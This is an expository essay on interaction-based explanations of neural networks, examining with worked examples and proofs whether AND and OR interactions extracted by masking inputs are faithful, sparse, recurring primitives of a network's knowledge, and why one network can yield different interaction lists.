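# Are interactions extracted from a single neural network faithful primitive patterns of its knowledge?

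## What is an interaction, and what would make it a primitive pattern of a network's knowledge?

Interaction-based explanation is a method in explainable AI, the field that studies why trained neural networks give the outputs they do. A network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a score through millions or billions of arithmetical steps, and nobody can work out the reason for the score by reading those steps directly. The best-known explanation methods assign an importance to each word or image patch separately. An interaction is a number assigned to a group of words or patches. It measures either the part of the score that appears only when the whole group is present or the part that appears when at least one member is. A few dozen of these numbers often add up to the network's score, and they still do when an experimenter blanks out parts of the input. Several researchers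 have therefore proposed that interactions are the primitives, or elementary patterns, that make up the network's knowledge.

Most of this work comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which has also raised a serious doubt about it. In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) declined to call the interactions faithful primitives yet, because nothing guaranteed that other networks trained for the same task would yield the same ones. Judging that doubt requires knowing how researchers extract interactions from a network.

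### Masking

We can treat the network as a function v with one numerical output. For a classifier, this output is usually the log-odds of the correct label, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network assigns to that label. The log-odds are 0 when p is one half and about 3 when p is 95 per cent. They have no upper limit, so they don't cap the sum of several effects.

The input consists of n variables, which may be words, image patches or parts of a 3D object. To measure what a group of variables contributes, the experimenter masks the others by replacing each with a baseline value that represents its absence. v(T) is the network's output when only the variables in the set T keep their original values. Chen and colleagues use the example "A stitch in time saves nine". This sentence has six words and therefore 64 masked versions, from all six words replaced to none, and each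 version goes through the network once. Their network is BERT, a language model from 2018, and the baseline is the vector that BERT uses for one of its special tokens. For other kinds of data, Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, used the average value of each variable (tables and most photographs), zero (handwritten digits) or the centre of the object (3D points).

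None of these truly removes part of the input, because the network still receives a grey patch or a special token in its place. In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) called the best choice of baseline an open problem and showed that the choice affects how many interactions are large. They then tuned the baseline to reduce that number. Every interaction is therefore relative to a baseline, and a different baseline may give a different effect.

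The computation required also limits what the method can describe. Each additional variable doubles the number of masked inputs, so Chen and colleagues picked eight to ten variables per input and kept everything else as a fixed background. Ten words require 1,024 masked inputs, and the computation took about 45 seconds per sentence for a pair of BERT models. The resulting interactions describe only how the chosen words act against that background, not how the network handles the whole sentence.

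### AND and OR interactions

The AND interaction comes from game theory. In 1963 the economist John Harsanyi published a formula for what a coalition of players gains beyond the gains of the smaller coalitions inside it, now known as the Harsanyi dividend. Put words in the place of players and the network's output in the place of the payoff, and the effect of a set S is

I_and(S) = the sum, over all subsets T of S, of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T),

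where |S| is the number of variables in S. The alternating signs look arbitrary, but they do something simple. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, give the equivalent recursive form: take the output when only S is present, and subtract the output on the fully masked input and the effects of every smaller group inside S. Whatever is left over belongs to S as a whole.

The standard illustration is the sentence "It is raining cats and dogs!" The words "raining", "cats", "and" and "dogs" mean heavy rain only when all four appear together. If the network's output depends on the idiom, the set of four words has an AND effect of its own, and masking any one of them removes that effect.

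Other words work the other way round. In "This movie is boring and disappointing", either adjective alone is enough to make the review negative, and the effect goes away only when both are masked. For such cases there is the OR interaction,

I_or(S) = minus the sum, over all subsets T of S, of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(N∖T),

where N is the set of all variables and N∖T is everything except T. For the empty set, both kinds of effect equal v(none), the output on the fully masked input. The AND formula starts from that empty input and puts variables in; the OR formula starts from the full input and takes variables out. In fact an OR interaction is an AND interaction with "masked" and "unmasked" exchanged. To rebuild an output from AND effects, one adds the effects of all sets that lie wholly inside the unmasked part. To rebuild it from OR effects, one adds v(none) and the effects of all sets that have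 at least one member there. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, proved that no other formula for OR effects passes this check on every masked input; the matching proof for AND effects is older.

The order of an interaction is the number of variables in it, so the idiom about rain has order four and the pair of adjectives has order two. An interaction is salient when its absolute effect exceeds a chosen threshold, commonly 5 per cent of the largest effect on that input. This threshold is a convention, and some experiments use 10 per cent or keep the hundred largest effects instead. Researchers call salient interactions "interaction primitives", although whether they are primitives is the question at issue.

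### Two words, worked through

For an input with two words, a network's outputs might be v(none) = 0, v(1) = 1, v(2) = 0.5 and v(1,2) = 3. These correspond to a probability for the correct label of 50 per cent with both words masked, 73 per cent with only word 1 visible, 62 per cent with only word 2 visible, and 95 per cent with both visible.

The AND effects are 1 − 0 = 1 for word 1, 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for word 2, and 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 1.5 for the pair. The OR effects are 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 for word 1, 3 − 1 = 2 for word 2, and −(3 − 0.5 − 1 + 0) = −1.5 for the pair. Each list, used alone, gives back all four outputs:

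| Words left in place | Network's output | From AND effects | From OR effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| word 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 |
| word 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
| both | 3 | 1 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 3 | 2.5 + 2 − 1.5 = 3 |

The AND and OR lists both describe the same function exactly, but they assign different effects. The AND list contains a bonus of 1.5 for having both words. The OR list contains a deduction of 1.5 when at least one word is present, plus much larger effects for the single words. Word 1 has an effect of 1 in the AND list and 2.5 in the OR list, even though "all present" and "at least one present" are the same condition for a set of one word. The effects differ because the AND list compares word 1 alone with an empty sentence, while the OR list compares the full sentence with one that lacks word 1. Both comparisons are correct, so word 1 has no single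 contribution until somebody picks a comparison.

Both kinds are useful because some patterns take fewer AND interactions to describe, and others take fewer OR interactions. If the outputs are instead 0 with nothing present and 2 in the other three cases, as with "boring" and "disappointing", the AND effects are 2, 2 and −2, while the OR effects are 0, 0 and 2. A single OR interaction then replaces three AND interactions. For the idiom about rain, a single AND interaction would replace several OR interactions.

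The more familiar importance scores can be calculated from interactions. Dividing each AND effect equally among the words in its set and adding up each word's shares gives the Shapley values, a standard way to share a payoff among players. Word 1 gets 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 and word 2 gets 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25, for a total of 3. The Shapley values don't show that half of the output depends on having both words at once. Interactions are useful mainly because they keep this information.

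### How a dividend became a "concept"

The arithmetic does not involve knowledge. That vocabulary came later, when Ren and colleagues applied the Harsanyi dividend to neural networks and called the salient interactions "interactive concepts". In their example, the words "take", "it" and "easy" jointly push the output towards the meaning "calm down", although the calculation returns only a set of words and a number, and the meaning is a human reading of them. They arranged the interactions in a causal graph, with words at the bottom and the network's score at the top, and specified that the graph describes causality between the network's input and its output, not causality in the data.

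By 2023 interactions were being called "symbolic concepts", and Li and Zhang asked in their conference paper whether they deserved the name. They called the claim "too counter-intuitive" to accept on existing evidence. I(S) might be only a transformation that makes the effects add up to the output, since the formula does this for any function. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) settled the question by defining an interactive concept as a salient interaction.

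Others in the group were a little more cautious. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Qihan Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) conceded that what counts as a concept is an open problem that also involves cognitive science and neuroscience, and set it aside. (The lead author of the 2021 paper is Jie Ren.) They asked instead whether a small set of primitive patterns can account for how the score changes as the input changes. That is a better question because experiments can help answer it. The group's later work is still ambitious. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) suggest that interactions may be more fundamental than neurons, because interactions recur across inputs and networks while individual neurons do not. On their account, an interaction belongs to the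 network as a whole rather than to any particular neuron.

### Four tests for a primitive

The requirements for calling an interaction a primitive pattern of a network's knowledge vary somewhat from paper to paper, but most of the argument relies on four tests.

The interactions should match the network's outputs on all 2^n masked inputs, a property the literature calls universal matching. They should also be few, since a thousand interactions to explain one sentence would be too many to call elementary. The AND and OR formulas guarantee the matching. The small number is mostly an empirical finding, though it has been proved under certain conditions.

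Interactions should also recur across inputs. If "light" and "front wheel" form a pattern for recognising motorbikes, the pair should turn up in many pictures of motorbikes. Zhang and colleagues checked this by collecting, for one network at a time, the 100 interactions that were most often salient in a category. That dictionary covered on average 83.0 per cent of the salient interactions in a photograph of a face with eyeglasses, and 68.7 per cent of those in a 3D motorbike. Some of this high coverage may come merely from salient interactions being small. Each input had nine parts, which allow only 90 AND and OR interactions of one or two parts, so a dictionary of 100 has room for all of them.

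*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test. It keeps a multiple-choice question the same and makes only trivial changes to the template around it, such as "Answers" to "ANSWERS". In one case the effect of the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, while that of the interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06. Even in examples where the model's answer stayed the same, 60 to 80 per cent of the salient interactions either changed sign or changed in size by more than a factor of two. This does not contradict the dictionary result, which counts only whether a set is salient again and ignores how large its effect is. Recurrence across inputs is therefore a weaker test when only the set has to be salient again than when its effect also has to stay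 similar.

The last test is whether the same interactions recur across networks. Interactions are easier to compare than inner layers, which have no common coordinates and so can't be matched directly. An interaction is a set of input variables, and "boring, disappointing" is the same set whichever network produced it. One can therefore list the salient interactions of two networks on the same sentence and measure what fraction of one list also appears in the other. Li and Zhang argued that if interactions are what a network learns about a task, different networks should learn similar ones. Ren, Gao and colleagues, however, defined faithful patterns by the other three properties alone.

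Li and Zhang had already run this test when Chen and colleagues held that it was missing. Li and Zhang reported overlaps from about 0.5 up to 0.95 as they restricted one list to stronger interactions, against less than 0.05 for randomly chosen sets. But the existing methods did not guarantee that other networks would share the interactions they extracted, because they chose interactions to match the outputs and to be few, and neither aim favours shared interactions. A network can learn regularities of the task and also overfit to accidents of its training data, and the effects of both go into the same short, exact sum. Chen and colleagues suspected that interactions found in only one network were "out-of-distribution signals without clear meanings".

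That argument has an important gap. An interaction that is an accident of one network's training may still be precisely what that network computes on this sentence. It would then be needed to explain why the network gave this answer, but not to describe the task. Jie Ren and colleagues, in their remark about causality, claimed only to describe the network. Chen and colleagues also require a "faithful" interaction to be true of the task.

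### What differs when two lists differ

Two lists of salient interactions for the same sentence can disagree because of differences in the extraction, the training run, or the architecture or data. We need to know the source of the disagreement before concluding anything about a network's knowledge.

The same network can yield different lists of interactions. In the two-word example, two lists match the same outputs exactly. In practice, researchers use AND and OR interactions together, and an optimiser divides each output between the two kinds. The optimiser may reach a different list if it starts from different numbers. When Chen and colleagues ran it from two starting points on the same trained BERT network, the two lists shared at most 21 per cent of their interactions. The choice of baseline, of the ten words and of the threshold can also change the list. *Reconciling Contradictory Views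 on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) warns that small noise in the output can significantly change the extracted interactions, especially those of high order.

A training run is one training of a network, with its own random starting weights and data order. Two runs of the same design on the same data give different functions, so their interactions may differ because the networks themselves differ. Li and Zhang included such pairs in their comparisons.

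A new architecture or new training data is a larger change than a new random start. Chen and colleagues compared BERT-base with BERT-large on film reviews, the image networks ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on handwritten digits, and the language models LLaMA and OPT-1.3B on predicting the next word. *Quantifying and Analyzing the Generalization Power of a DNN* (2025) trains a second network on the test samples and checks whether the original network's interactions also appear in it. Surviving one of these changes is stronger evidence that an interaction reflects the task than surviving only a new random start.

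Interactions extracted from two separately trained copies of BERT-base can differ because of the training, the extraction, or both. Between BERT-base and BERT-large, the difference in size is another possible cause. If two extractions from a single unchanged network can share as little as a fifth of their interactions, a low overlap between two networks is not by itself evidence that they have learned different things.

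## What do accurate and sparse interactions prove about one network?

Three of the four tests for a primitive require only one network. Its interactions must match its outputs, be few, and recur on other inputs. These tests differ greatly in difficulty. Every network passes the matching test, and a network can have few interactions for reasons that have little to do with knowledge.

### Matching is an identity

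The proof of universal matching takes a few lines. Take any set T of unmasked variables and add up the AND effects of all sets S inside T, including the empty set. By definition, each effect is a sum of outputs v(L), one for every set L inside S, with the sign (−1)^(|S|−|L|). The total is therefore also a sum of outputs v(L), and we only have to count how often each one enters with a plus and with a minus. The output v(L) enters once for every S that contains L and lies inside T. If T has r more variables than L, there are r ways to add one of them to L, r(r − 1)/2 ways to add two, and so on. The coefficient of v(L) is

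1 − r + r(r − 1)/2 − … ± 1 = (1 − 1)^r,

which is 0 whenever r is at least 1. Every output cancels except v(T), for which r is 0 and the coefficient is 1. So the total is v(T).

Swapping "masked" and "unmasked" gives the proof for OR effects. When researchers use both AND and OR effects, they split each output into two parts, one for each kind. Each list of effects matches its part, so the two lists together match the whole output, however the researchers split it.

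The proof of matching uses no fact about training, layers or data, so it also holds for a network with random starting weights or a table of random outputs. With ten variables, it converts 1,024 outputs into 1,024 AND effects, from which the outputs can be recovered. As far as matching goes, the effects are therefore just a transformation of the outputs, which is what Li and Zhang worried about.

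Qin and colleagues nevertheless treat the exact match as theoretical grounds for regarding interactions as the inference patterns that make up a language model's internal logic. The match can't support that conclusion, because interactions depend only on the network's outputs for masked inputs. Two networks with the same outputs on those inputs have the same AND interactions, even if they compute those outputs differently.

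Two networks can have the same interactions but compute their outputs differently. Let a and b be 1 when a variable is present and 0 when it is masked. One network computes max(0, a + b − 1) with a single unit that is active only when both variables are present. Another computes (a + b − |a − b|)/2 and has no such unit. Both networks return 1 when both variables are present and 0 in the other three cases, so each has one AND interaction, between the two variables, with an effect of 1. The networks also compute different functions, since their outputs at a = b = 0.5 are 0 and 0.5, but masking never produces that input.

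Zhang and colleagues concede part of this, writing that AND and OR interactions are not the only possible representation of a network's inference patterns, and that the explanation is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes.

### Sparsity could have failed

The algebra does not guarantee that most of the effects are small. In their paper on sparsity, Ren and colleagues describe several kinds of output for which the match is exact but many effects are large.

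Random noise can produce a long list of salient interactions. The effect of a set of k variables is a signed sum of 2^k outputs, so if every output contains independent noise of equal variance, the noise in the effect has 2^k times that variance. For a set of ten variables, its standard deviation is 32 times that of the noise in a single output. The list is also long for a network that outputs +1 when an odd number of variables is visible and −1 when the number is even. Every set of k variables then has an effect of size 2^k, so with ten variables and a threshold of 5 per cent of the largest effect, 386 AND interactions are salient. Periodic outputs, such as the sine of a sum, also produce long lists. A network that recognises the sky from any one of many blue patches does too if only AND interactions are allowed, although a single OR interaction would describe it.

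A short list is therefore a real finding about a network's outputs. Ren and colleagues proved that a network has few AND interactions on an input when it meets three conditions:

- **No interactions of very high order.** No interaction has more than M variables, where M is smaller than n. Ren and colleagues argue that a pattern of a hundred words that disappears when any one of them is missing would usually be a product of overfitting.
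- **A rising average.** The average output over all masked inputs with m visible variables must not fall as m grows. A particular word may still lower the score, as long as more words raise it on average.
- **A limited drop.** When only m′ of m visible variables remain, the average must keep at least the fraction (m′/m)^p of its height above the output for the fully masked input. If p is 1, half of the words keep at least half of the score; if p is 2, they keep at least a quarter. On three language models p averaged between 1.1 and 1.2.

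Under these conditions, the number of salient interactions of each order grows at most as n raised to a power close to p, as long as positive and negative effects do not nearly cancel. The number of possible interactions usually grows much faster.

Ren and colleagues checked the result on 1,000 sentences from a reading-comprehension data set. They used ten words from each sentence as variables, which gives 1,024 possible AND interactions per sentence.

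| Language model | Sentences with a rising average | Salient interactions on those sentences | Salient interactions on the others | Upper bound from the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 29 | 43 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 51 | 80 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30 | 66 | 184 |

The counts and bounds are averages, and the counts vary widely between sentences. For OPT-1.3B the standard deviation was 52, so at least one sentence must have had well over a hundred salient interactions. The real counts are far below the bounds, and they stay low on the 10 to 15 per cent of sentences that violate the rising-average condition, so the conditions are sufficient for sparsity but not necessary. Ren and colleagues set M to 9 with ten variables, so the condition on high orders excludes only one of the 1,024 interactions, the one that contains all ten words.

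### The newer bound

Zhang and colleagues need only two conditions, and their result covers AND and OR interactions together. They scale the outputs so that the fully masked input has an output of 0 and the full input an output just below 1. The average output must rise with the number of visible variables, and it must rise smoothly. Smoothness means that the average gain from one more variable changes by at most C/n from one step to the next, where C is a constant. The number of salient interactions is then at most

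U = M / (ηε).

M has a new meaning here. Each order has two totals, the signed sum of its AND effects and the signed sum of its OR effects. M is the smallest sum of the absolute values of these totals that can reproduce the average outputs to within ε. If the average output rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, single-variable effects that add up to about 1 are enough, so M is about 1.

The interactions must reproduce the output on every masked input to within ε, and an interaction is salient if its absolute effect exceeds the same ε. In the experiments, ε was 2 per cent of the average difference between the outputs for the full and the fully masked input.

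The remaining term, η, measures cancellation. If two effects of the same order are +3 and −2, they add up to 1 while their absolute values add up to 5, which gives a ratio of 0.2. η is the same ratio with all orders included. It lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means that large positive and negative effects largely cancel, leaving modest totals.

The absolute effects of all interactions can total at most M/η, and each salient interaction contributes at least ε, so at most M/(ηε) interactions can be salient. Zhang and colleagues measured an average η of 0.376 on language models. With M at 1 and ε at 0.02, that limits the salient interactions to 133 of the 2,048 possible, while an η of 0.1 would allow 500. They found η above 0.1 on 96.6 per cent of inputs to language models and 86.9 per cent of inputs to image networks, where the average was 0.247.

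How much this proves depends on η, and Zhang and colleagues say they did not derive its distribution. Calculating η requires the absolute effects of all interactions, so the interactions must be extracted first. The bound's explanation for why interactions are few therefore relies partly on another empirical fact, that their effects don't cancel too much. As evidence that M is small, Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 random curves of average outputs that satisfied both conditions for each setting and reported the 95th percentile of M. However, a trained network's curve may not resemble a typical random curve.

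### How few, and how accurate

The measured counts are better evidence than the bounds. Zhang and colleagues extracted interactions from four image networks on 1,000 photographs, from language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 100 sentences, and from PointNet, a network for 3D objects, on 100 motorbikes. The average number of salient interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models, out of 2,048 possible AND and OR interactions for inputs with ten variables and 1,024 for inputs with nine. Larger models did not have clearly more or fewer salient interactions than smaller ones.

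They then kept only the 100 largest effects and a constant, and compared the resulting sums with the network's outputs on all masked inputs. The sums accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the outputs (R² = 0.997). This variation was measured around each input's own average, so differences between photographs do not raise the figure.

About a hundred numbers reproduce 1,024 outputs with very little error. A table of random outputs could not be compressed this way. Reproducing it exactly would generally take about a thousand AND and OR effects, however they were chosen. So trained networks behave much more simply on the masked inputs than they could have.

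But simple behaviour may not reflect much knowledge. A rule that adds up ten arbitrary positive weights has ten AND interactions and satisfies both of the newer conditions without any training. Shortcuts in the data can also make a trained network simpler. Li and Zhang altered a set of bird pictures so that every bird was blue and every background red. On these pictures, interactions among several image patches made up a small share of the total effect, because colour was enough to solve the task. The interactions correctly describe what those networks do, but they aren't evidence that the networks learned what a bird looks like.

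### What the experimenter decides

Before anyone can count interactions, somebody has to choose the variables, the baseline and the method of extraction.

The extracted interactions depend partly on how researchers choose the input variables. For photographs, Zhang and colleagues divided the activations of an early layer into a grid of 25 blocks and used the ten with the largest average activation as variables. They left the other 15 unmasked. Their "image patches" are therefore blocks of internal activations, not squares of pixels. For sentences, they picked meaningful phrases by hand. If the phrase "green hand", meaning a beginner, is one variable, its effect has order one. If "green" and "hand" are separate variables, the same idiom produces an interaction of order two. Qin and colleagues used words as variables instead of tokens, the pieces into which a language model splits text, because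 models split text differently. For example, Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into two tokens, while Qwen3-8B keeps it whole.

Words that the experimenter leaves off the list of variables still contribute to the measured effects. Ren and colleagues show that if a variable i moves from the list to the fixed background, the new effect of a set S is the old effect of S plus the old effect of S together with i. In the two-word example with outputs 0, 1, 0.5 and 3, word 1 had an AND effect of 1 and the pair had an effect of 1.5. If word 2 is always visible, the effect of word 1 becomes 2.5. For a sentence of 30 words with ten variables, applying the rule repeatedly makes each listed effect the sum of about a million effects from the full sentence. A short list for the ten words doesn't show whether few or many of the full-sentence effects are non-negligible, because many effects can combine into one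 or cancel out.

The baseline affects every output except that of the full input. Suppose a different baseline changes the outputs in the two-word example from 0, 1 and 0.5 to 1, 2 and 1.5, while the output for both words remains 3. The effect of the pair falls from 1.5 to 0.5, although the network is the same. Ren and colleagues give a more general description for smooth functions, which can be written as a Taylor series around the baseline, a sum of products of the variables' distances from their baseline values. The AND effect of S is the sum of all terms that contain every variable in S and no others. Changing the baseline means expanding the function around another point.

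Qin and colleagues point out that blurring part of a picture, instead of greying it out, removes fine detail but leaves coarse shapes, so that part is not absent either. For text, they regard a special mask token as a clean solution, but they had to use different tokens for different models. They used the token for unknown words in Llama-2, a reserved token in Llama-3, and, in many of the Qwen models, a padding token that also marks the end of a text. An end-of-text marker in the middle of a question is not the same as a missing word. Using different tokens also makes the models harder to compare, because some of the difference in their interactions may come from the masks.

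The extraction method itself favours short lists. Zhang and colleagues chose the AND and OR effects that minimised the sum of all absolute effects while keeping the error on every masked input below ε. This method is related to LASSO, a statistical method that pushes small coefficients to zero. The low counts therefore partly reflect the procedure, but not entirely, because Ren and colleagues found short lists using only AND interactions, which the network's outputs determine completely once the variables and the baseline are fixed. When both AND and OR interactions are allowed, several different lists may be equally short.

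### The same interaction on another input

Recurrence across inputs is a more informative test than matching, because no formula guarantees it. One dictionary of 100 interactions covered 83.0 per cent of the salient interactions in faces with eyeglasses, and another covered 68.7 per cent of those in motorbikes. The first came from 50 photographs in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and the second from 100 objects in ShapeNet, a collection of 3D shapes. A hundred interactions picked at random from the 1,024 possible ones would cover about 10 per cent, though the small size of many salient interactions may explain some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues also do not describe a separate set of test pictures, so each picture seems to have helped build the dictionary it was tested against.

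Li and Zhang reported similar coverage in 2023, with dictionaries of 30 to 100 interactions that included more than 60 to 80 per cent of the salient ones. They also checked whether an interaction keeps its sign, which is a stricter requirement. For each interaction, they took the inputs of one category on which it was salient and calculated the share of its effects that had the more common sign. The average share was usually above 0.8, whereas random signs would give about 0.5. The size of an effect is sometimes stable too. In examples from Ren and colleagues, the interaction between a motorbike's light and front wheel had an effect of between 1.72 and 1.96 on five motorbikes.

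The best evidence that recurrence is related to learning comes from networks that Li and Zhang deliberately trained badly. The networks predicted locations inside a building from wifi signal strength, and some of their training examples had random labels. When much of the data had random labels, a dictionary covered far fewer of the salient interactions, and the signs became less consistent. Noise in the training inputs had the same effect. The interactions still added up exactly to the networks' outputs, as they must, so a network that memorises arbitrary labels passes the matching test as easily as any other but does worse on recurrence.

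Ren and colleagues argue that recurrence follows from matching and sparsity, because the network would have an extremely large number of patterns if every input had its own salient interactions. This argument makes recurrence plausible but does not prove it, since the definitions do not limit the total number of patterns a network may have.

All of these favourable results come from inputs with corresponding parts, such as the front wheel of a motorbike or the nose on a face. Two sentences seldom contain the same ten words, so for language models Qin and colleagues kept the question the same and varied only the template. The interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. When the answer changed, about half of the salient interactions reversed their sign, and only 2.7 to 6.8 per cent kept both their sign and roughly their size.

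To compare 50 open models, they divided the change in each effect by the average of its absolute values under the two templates. The result is 0 if the effect stays the same and 2 if it changes sign. Model averages ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. For two effects of the same sign, even 1.27 means that one is about four and a half times the other. Interactions among few words were the most stable. Interactions were also generally more stable in larger models, models with instruction training, and models that saw a worked example in the prompt. Changing the saliency threshold hardly affected the ranking.

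The instability across templates does not show that these interactions are unfaithful to the network. The template is part of the fixed background, so by the rule for omitted variables, each effect among the question's words includes their joint effects with the template. If the model combines "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" differently after "ANSWERS" than after "Answers", the interactions should change. Some of the instability may also come from the extraction, because Qin and colleagues fitted a new AND-OR split under each template. Their results do count against the idea that a set of words corresponds to the same piece of the model's knowledge across prompts. That idea has reasonable support for small classifiers with corresponding parts, but much less for language models.

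All three tests use only one network, so a pattern it learned by an accident of training can pass them. Suppose an image network has accidentally learned to raise its score whenever a motorbike's seat and handle are both visible. The pair could have a large effect on the score of every motorbike and appear in the dictionary, even if no other network trained for the task had learned anything similar. The tests also do not cover the network's inner steps, or show whether another list for the same network would be just as short and accurate.

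## Why can the same trained network yield different interactions?

A trained network always returns the same output for the same masked sentence. Li and Zhang point out that if researchers use only AND interactions, or only OR interactions, these outputs determine every effect once the words and the baseline are chosen. Ten words give 1,024 outputs and 1,024 effects, so there is one equation for each unknown.

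The same network can yield different interactions because AND and OR interactions are used together. This gives 2,048 effects but still only 1,024 outputs to match, so infinitely many lists of effects match the outputs exactly. Researchers accept this because either kind alone may need a very long list. In the blue sky example, even five patches require 31 AND interactions instead of one OR interaction.

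### The AND-OR split

To use both kinds, researchers divide the output for each masked input T into two parts:

v_and(T) = 0.5 · v(T) + γ(T)

v_or(T) = 0.5 · v(T) − γ(T)

The method applies the AND formula to v_and and the OR formula to v_or. Each masked input has its own free number, γ(T), which cancels when v_and and v_or are added. The interactions therefore match the network's outputs for any choice of γ values.

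Suppose that the output is 3 when four particular words out of ten are visible. With γ at 0, the AND and OR parts are 1.5 each. With γ at 1.5, the AND part is 3 and the OR part is 0. With γ at 10, they are 11.5 and −8.5, which still add up to 3. Raising this γ by 1 changes the AND effects of the 64 sets that contain all four visible words and the OR effects of the 16 sets that contain all six masked words. Each effect changes by 1, some up and some down.

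Li and Zhang choose the γ's that minimise

L(γ) = the sum, over all sets S, of |I_and(S)| + |I_or(S)|.

Minimising this total is much easier than minimising the number of interactions, and it tends to push small effects to exactly zero. Chen and colleagues justify the choice by Occam's razor, arguing that people usually regard the simplest explanation as the most faithful.

In 2026, Qin and colleagues use the same split and loss for large language models. The formulas also appear in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* and in *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026), which studies how deleting some of a network's parameters affects its interactions. Any ambiguity in the split therefore affects current work as well as experiments on BERT.

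### A case that sparsity settles

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function of five variables, each equal to 1 when visible and 0 when masked:

f = x1x2x3 + x2x3 + x3x4 + (x4 OR x5).

As written, f has three AND interactions and one OR interaction, each with an effect of 1. But x4 OR x5 equals x4 + x5 − x4x5, so f can also be written as six AND interactions. Both lists match f on all 32 masked inputs. The loss is 4 for the first list and 6 for the second, so minimising it rules out the second.

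It also rules out every other list. When all variables are visible, every interaction is active, so all the effects except those of the empty set must add up to v(all) − v(none), which is 4 here. Their absolute values must add up to at least 4, and they add up to exactly 4 only if no effect is negative. So any alternative to the list of four would have to contain no negative effects.

Only one set of AND and OR interactions fits f without negative effects. The output is 0 when only x1, only x2 or only x3 is visible, so those variables can't have an effect on their own or belong to any OR interaction. The output is 1 when either x4 or x5 is visible and still 1 when both are, so they must form an OR interaction with an effect of 1. The rest of f must come from AND interactions, which it determines uniquely.

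### A case that it cannot settle

The trouble starts with a simpler function, x1 + x2, in which each variable adds 1 to the output. The obvious description is two single-variable interactions. There is another one:

| Visible | x1 + x2 | x1 OR x2 | x1 AND x2 | OR plus AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one of them | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Both descriptions consist of two interactions with an effect of 1, so the effects add up to 2 in each. They have no interaction in common. Someone who reads the list of single variables will conclude that the variables act independently, while someone who reads the other list will conclude that the network treats them as a pair. Counting the interactions doesn't help choose between the descriptions either, since each has two.

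Chen and colleagues' own example does not contain such a tie, but ties follow directly from their definitions and are very common. The two-word input with outputs of 0, 1, 0.5 and 3 had AND effects of 1 for word 1, 0.5 for word 2 and 1.5 for the pair. Subtracting c from each word's effect and adding c to both the OR and AND effects of the pair gives 1 − c, 0.5 − c, c and 1.5 + c, respectively. These effects match all four outputs and have a loss of 3 for every c between 0 and 0.5. The AND effect of the pair can therefore be anything from 1.5 to 2 without changing the loss.

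The same exchange works inside a longer list. If two words in the sparsest list have single-word effects of the same sign, moving a little of both effects into the pair gives another list that is equally sparse. The move can't make the list less sparse, and it can't make it sparser because the list was already the sparsest. Ten words that each add 1 to the score can be arranged in five pairs in 945 ways, and each arrangement gives ten interactions that are together as sparse as the ten single-word effects.

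A single word is enough to create a small tie for the sparsest list. AND and OR mean the same thing for a set of one word, so an effect of 2 can appear as 2 in the AND list, 2 in the OR list, or 1 in each. The sparsest list is therefore unique only if no single word has an effect of its own. The standard examples, "raining cats and dogs" and "boring and disappointing", meet this condition in their idealised form, so the loss has one solution for each. Most sentences contain words that have effects of their own, so their sparsest list is not unique.

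### Ties or unfinished optimisation

Chen and colleagues describe the different results of two extractions as "two local minima with similar loss values". A local minimum is a setting that no small change improves, even if a better one exists further away. In this loss function, unlike many in machine learning, every local minimum is as good as the best one.

Each interaction is a sum of network outputs and γ's with fixed coefficients, so it is a linear function of the γ's. Li and Zhang write this as a matrix multiplied by a vector. The absolute value of a linear function is V-shaped, and the loss is a sum of such functions, so it is convex. This means that between any two settings of γ, the loss never rises above the straight line joining its values at those settings.

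Suppose that one extraction stops at a loss of 50 and another at 48. Moving one per cent of the way from the first setting of the γ's to the second brings the loss to at most 49.98. Any shorter step in that direction also lowers the loss, so the extraction that stopped at 50 had not reached even a local minimum. Two extractions that have both reached a minimum must therefore have the same loss, and so must every mixture of their γ's.

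With the same outputs and loss function, one network can therefore yield different lists only if the lists tie for the lowest loss or at least one optimisation stopped too early. Losses that are similar but not equal suggest that an optimisation stopped too early, though there may also be ties. Gradient descent, which Chen and colleagues use, can easily stop too early because the slope of an absolute value doesn't get smaller near zero, so steps of a fixed size keep jumping across the minimum.

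It should be possible to separate the two causes. Minimising a sum of absolute values under linear conditions is a linear programme, which standard software can solve exactly, and one with 1,024 free numbers is small. The same software could also find each interaction's smallest and largest effect across all the sparsest lists. In the two-word example, the pair's AND effect ranges from 1.5 to 2, so every sparsest list includes it, while the OR effect ranges from 0 to 0.5, so a sparsest list can leave it out. From these ranges, a user could see which parts of an explanation come from the network's outputs and the sparsity rule, and which depend on where the optimiser stopped.

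### Two random starts on the same network

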